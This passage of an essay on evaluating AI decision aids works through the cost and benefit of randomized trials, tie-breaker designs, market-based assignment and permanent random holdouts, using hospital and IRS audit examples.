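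The tax simulation fits this pattern surprisingly well, although it estimated a population average rather than a difference between options. Bin sampling raised $2.1 million less than following the predictions when set for revenue, and $3.1 million less when set for accuracy. The standard deviation was 31.0% in the first setting, so the square-root rule predicts 31.0 × √(2.1/3.1), or about 25.5%, in the second. The actual figure was 24.5%, but the revenue figures are uncertain enough that the match may be luck.

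*Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) describes the best achievable combinations of regret and error as a frontier. Improving a badly designed experiment can reduce both, but once an experiment is on the frontier, reducing one increases the other. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) derives a related limit, which is that experimenters have to accept more regret if they want repeated runs to divide cases between the options in much the same way.

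### Deciding whether a trial is worth its cost

How much regret a hospital should accept depends on how many later patients will benefit from the answer and how likely the answer is to change their care. The bound doesn't determine that amount. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose a hospital group plans to use an AI's advice in treating 100,000 patients. Without the advice, 10% of them would have a bad outcome. The advice changes this by one percentage point, but nobody knows whether the rate falls to 9% or rises to 11%. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, the hospital group needs about 14,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would withhold the advice for 14,000 patients, show it for another 14,000, and use the result to decide whether to show it for the other 72,000.

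Suppose experts think the advice is 80% likely to help. If it does help, withholding it from 14,000 patients leads to 140 more bad outcomes, and if it harms, withholding it prevents 140. The expected cost of withholding is

0.8 × 140 − 0.2 × 140 = 84 bad outcomes

The trial is useful if the advice turns out to be harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is, and an 80% chance that the trial would then detect the harm. Removing the advice would prevent 720 bad outcomes among the remaining 72,000 patients, so the expected saving is

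0.2 × 0.8 × 720 = 115 bad outcomes

On these figures, the trial prevents about 31 more bad outcomes than it causes. If experts are 95% sure that the advice helps, the expected number of bad outcomes caused rises to 126 and the expected number prevented falls to 29, so the trial does more harm than good. The two numbers are equal when experts are about 84% sure. At 50%, the expected number caused is zero, which is the closest this calculation comes to equipoise.

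The calculation assumes that the hospital would otherwise show the advice for everyone, and that it would stop only if the trial found significant harm. It also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent of one another, that the advice stays the same throughout, and that the hospital knows all the results before it treats the next patient.

The last assumption matters a great deal. If the hospital treats another 20,000 patients while it waits for the final results, only 52,000 remain to benefit, and the expected saving falls to 83, slightly less than the loss of 84 from randomizing. But for a larger hospital group with a million decisions ahead, the expected saving at 95% confidence would be 389, well above the loss of 126. Someone nearly certain that the advice helps may therefore still have good reason to test it before a whole country adopts it.

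The same method shows how large the exploration share should be. At 80% confidence, with the precision held constant, the results are:

| Share withheld | Patients in the trial | Patients without advice | Expected cost | Expected saving | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28,000 | 14,000 | 84 | 115 | +31 |
| 30% | 33,300 | 10,000 | 60 | 107 | +47 |
| 10% | 77,800 | 7,800 | 47 | 36 | −11 |
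| 5% | 147,400 | 7,400 | – | – | too few patients |

The best share here is slightly under a third. At 10%, the trial would take so long that, if the advice is harmful, the hospital would give it to 70,000 patients before finding out. At 95% confidence, no share makes a trial of this precision worthwhile. Withholding the advice from even the smallest possible number of patients, about 7,000, would have an expected loss of 63, while the trial could save at most 40, even if the answer came immediately.

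In all these calculations, a good outcome for one patient cancels a bad outcome for another. But the patients without advice bear the expected loss, and later patients get the benefit. That may be acceptable when the expected loss per person is small, as it is here (0.6 percentage points), but not when it is as large as in the ECMO trials.

### Randomizing where less is at stake

A hospital can get more evidence for the same loss by randomizing mainly the cases in which the AI rates one treatment only slightly above the other. A tie-breaker design does this by replacing the AI's single threshold with two. Patients above the upper threshold get one treatment, those below the lower threshold get the other, and those in between are assigned at random. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, studied how wide that middle band should be. *Kernel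 regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) describes how they calculated the precision for each width.

In a simple version, scores are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold and outcomes follow a straight line in each treatment group. If the hospital randomizes the middle fraction Δ of patients, the information about the average effect, relative to randomizing everyone, is

1 − ¾(1 − Δ²)²

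With no randomization, the hospital gets 25% of the information it would get from randomizing everyone, because it can still compare the lines on either side of the threshold. Randomizing the middle half raises this to 58%. Suppose also that the benefit of the AI's choice is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The expected loss is then Δ² times the loss from randomizing everyone, because the hospital randomizes fewer patients and they have less at stake on average. Randomizing the middle half therefore leads to 25% of the loss from randomizing everyone.

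A tie-breaker design doesn't show what the other treatment would do for patients far from the threshold, so the hospital has to assume that the straight lines hold for them too. If the AI's recommendations are badly wrong for those patients, the design may miss it. The study's planners may also not know which statistical model someone will later fit to the data. A falling curve like Stripe's avoids this problem by randomizing some patients far from the threshold as well, but more patients are then likely to get the worse treatment. Randomizing only the middle band is enough for a hospital that is just considering a small change to its threshold.

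Another way to reduce the loss is to give people a better chance of the treatment likely to suit them. Narita (2021), in *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, proposes a design called Experiment-as-Market. Participants receive equal amounts of artificial money and use it to buy chances of receiving each treatment. A treatment costs less for people whom earlier evidence suggests it will help more, and people with strong preferences can spend their money on the treatment they want. The researchers then assign treatments at random according to those chances and correct for the differences in chances in the analysis.

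Narita shows that this design can give unbiased estimates of the same effects as an ordinary trial, and that participants have little to gain by misstating their preferences. He applied it to data from a Kenyan experiment on cleaning water sources. Participants' predicted welfare improved, while the estimated effects and their precision were similar to those of a standard trial. Because he only recalculated results from existing data, this doesn't show how people would behave in such a market.

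Uneven chances usually reduce precision somewhat. Suppose the AI's advice is expected to prevent four bad outcomes per 100 patients in one half of the cases and none in the other half. If the hospital raises the first group's chance of advice from 50% to 80% and lowers the second group's to 20%, it expects 6 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. But q(1 − q), where q is the chance of advice, falls from 0.25 to 0.16 in both groups, so the hospital needs 56% more patients for the same precision. This is still worthwhile if patients are plentiful and the predictions are roughly right. If the predictions are wrong, the estimate remains unbiased, but the expected benefit to participants disappears.

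### Keeping a random share for models that change

Since a company may replace its AI model soon after a trial, a hospital could keep randomizing indefinitely, withholding the AI's advice in a small share of cases. The IRS's 1,500 randomly selected research audits serve a similar purpose, because tax laws and methods of cheating change and one large random study would soon be out of date.

If the hospital group handles 100,000 cases a year and withholds advice in 5% of them, it can measure the effect of the advice to within about 0.85 percentage points. If an update caused the advice to raise bad outcomes from 10% to 11%, the group would have about a 63% chance of detecting the harm within a year. It would almost certainly detect an increase to 12%. But if the company replaced the model every three months, the margin of error for each version would be about 1.7 points, too wide to distinguish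 a slightly helpful version from a slightly harmful one. Withholding advice in 5% of cases is therefore useful mainly for detecting large failures.

If the advice does help by one point, the alarm leads to about 50 additional bad outcomes a year. That is hard to defend for a tool that never changes and has already passed a good trial, but easier to defend for one that is updated repeatedly, since each update could change whether it helps. The hospital could raise the share after a major update and lower it again once results look normal, as long as it records the share that applied to each case.

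The hospital must also decide whether to withhold advice for selected patients or from selected clinicians. If it withholds advice for a few patients of doctors who normally use the tool, Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect will distort the result. A permanent group of clinicians without the tool avoids that problem, but differences between a handful of clinicians could easily hide an effect of one point. The same clinicians' patients would also go without the advice every year.

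### What remains too expensive to learn

Almost no exploration budget is large enough to detect a change in the rate of rare disasters. Suppose a disaster occurs in 1 of 100,000 cases without the advice and in 2 of 100,000 with it. By the usual formula, detecting this difference would take about 2.4 million patients per group. If the hospital has seen no disaster in 14,000 cases with the advice, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 4,700. It would learn more from investigating near misses or testing the AI on invented emergencies, although neither would show how often disasters happen in practice.

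Small groups are hard to study for a similar reason. If 2% of patients have a particular condition, the hospital would need 1.4 million patients to find the 28,000 required for an even split, even if it included everyone with the condition. The IRS has already lost some of its ability to study people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. GAO reports that the IRS's research audits used to include more than 2,500 of these returns, but that the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 a year. With a fifth as many returns, the margin of error is about 2.2 times as wide. IRS officials hope to fill the gap with data from operational audits, but a model or an official chose those returns because they looked suspicious.

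More money doesn't help when a decision will be made only once. A government could toss a coin to decide whether to sign a particular treaty, but it would still observe only one outcome. It could instead randomize similar, smaller decisions and hope the results carry over, or test the AI's record on other forecasts.
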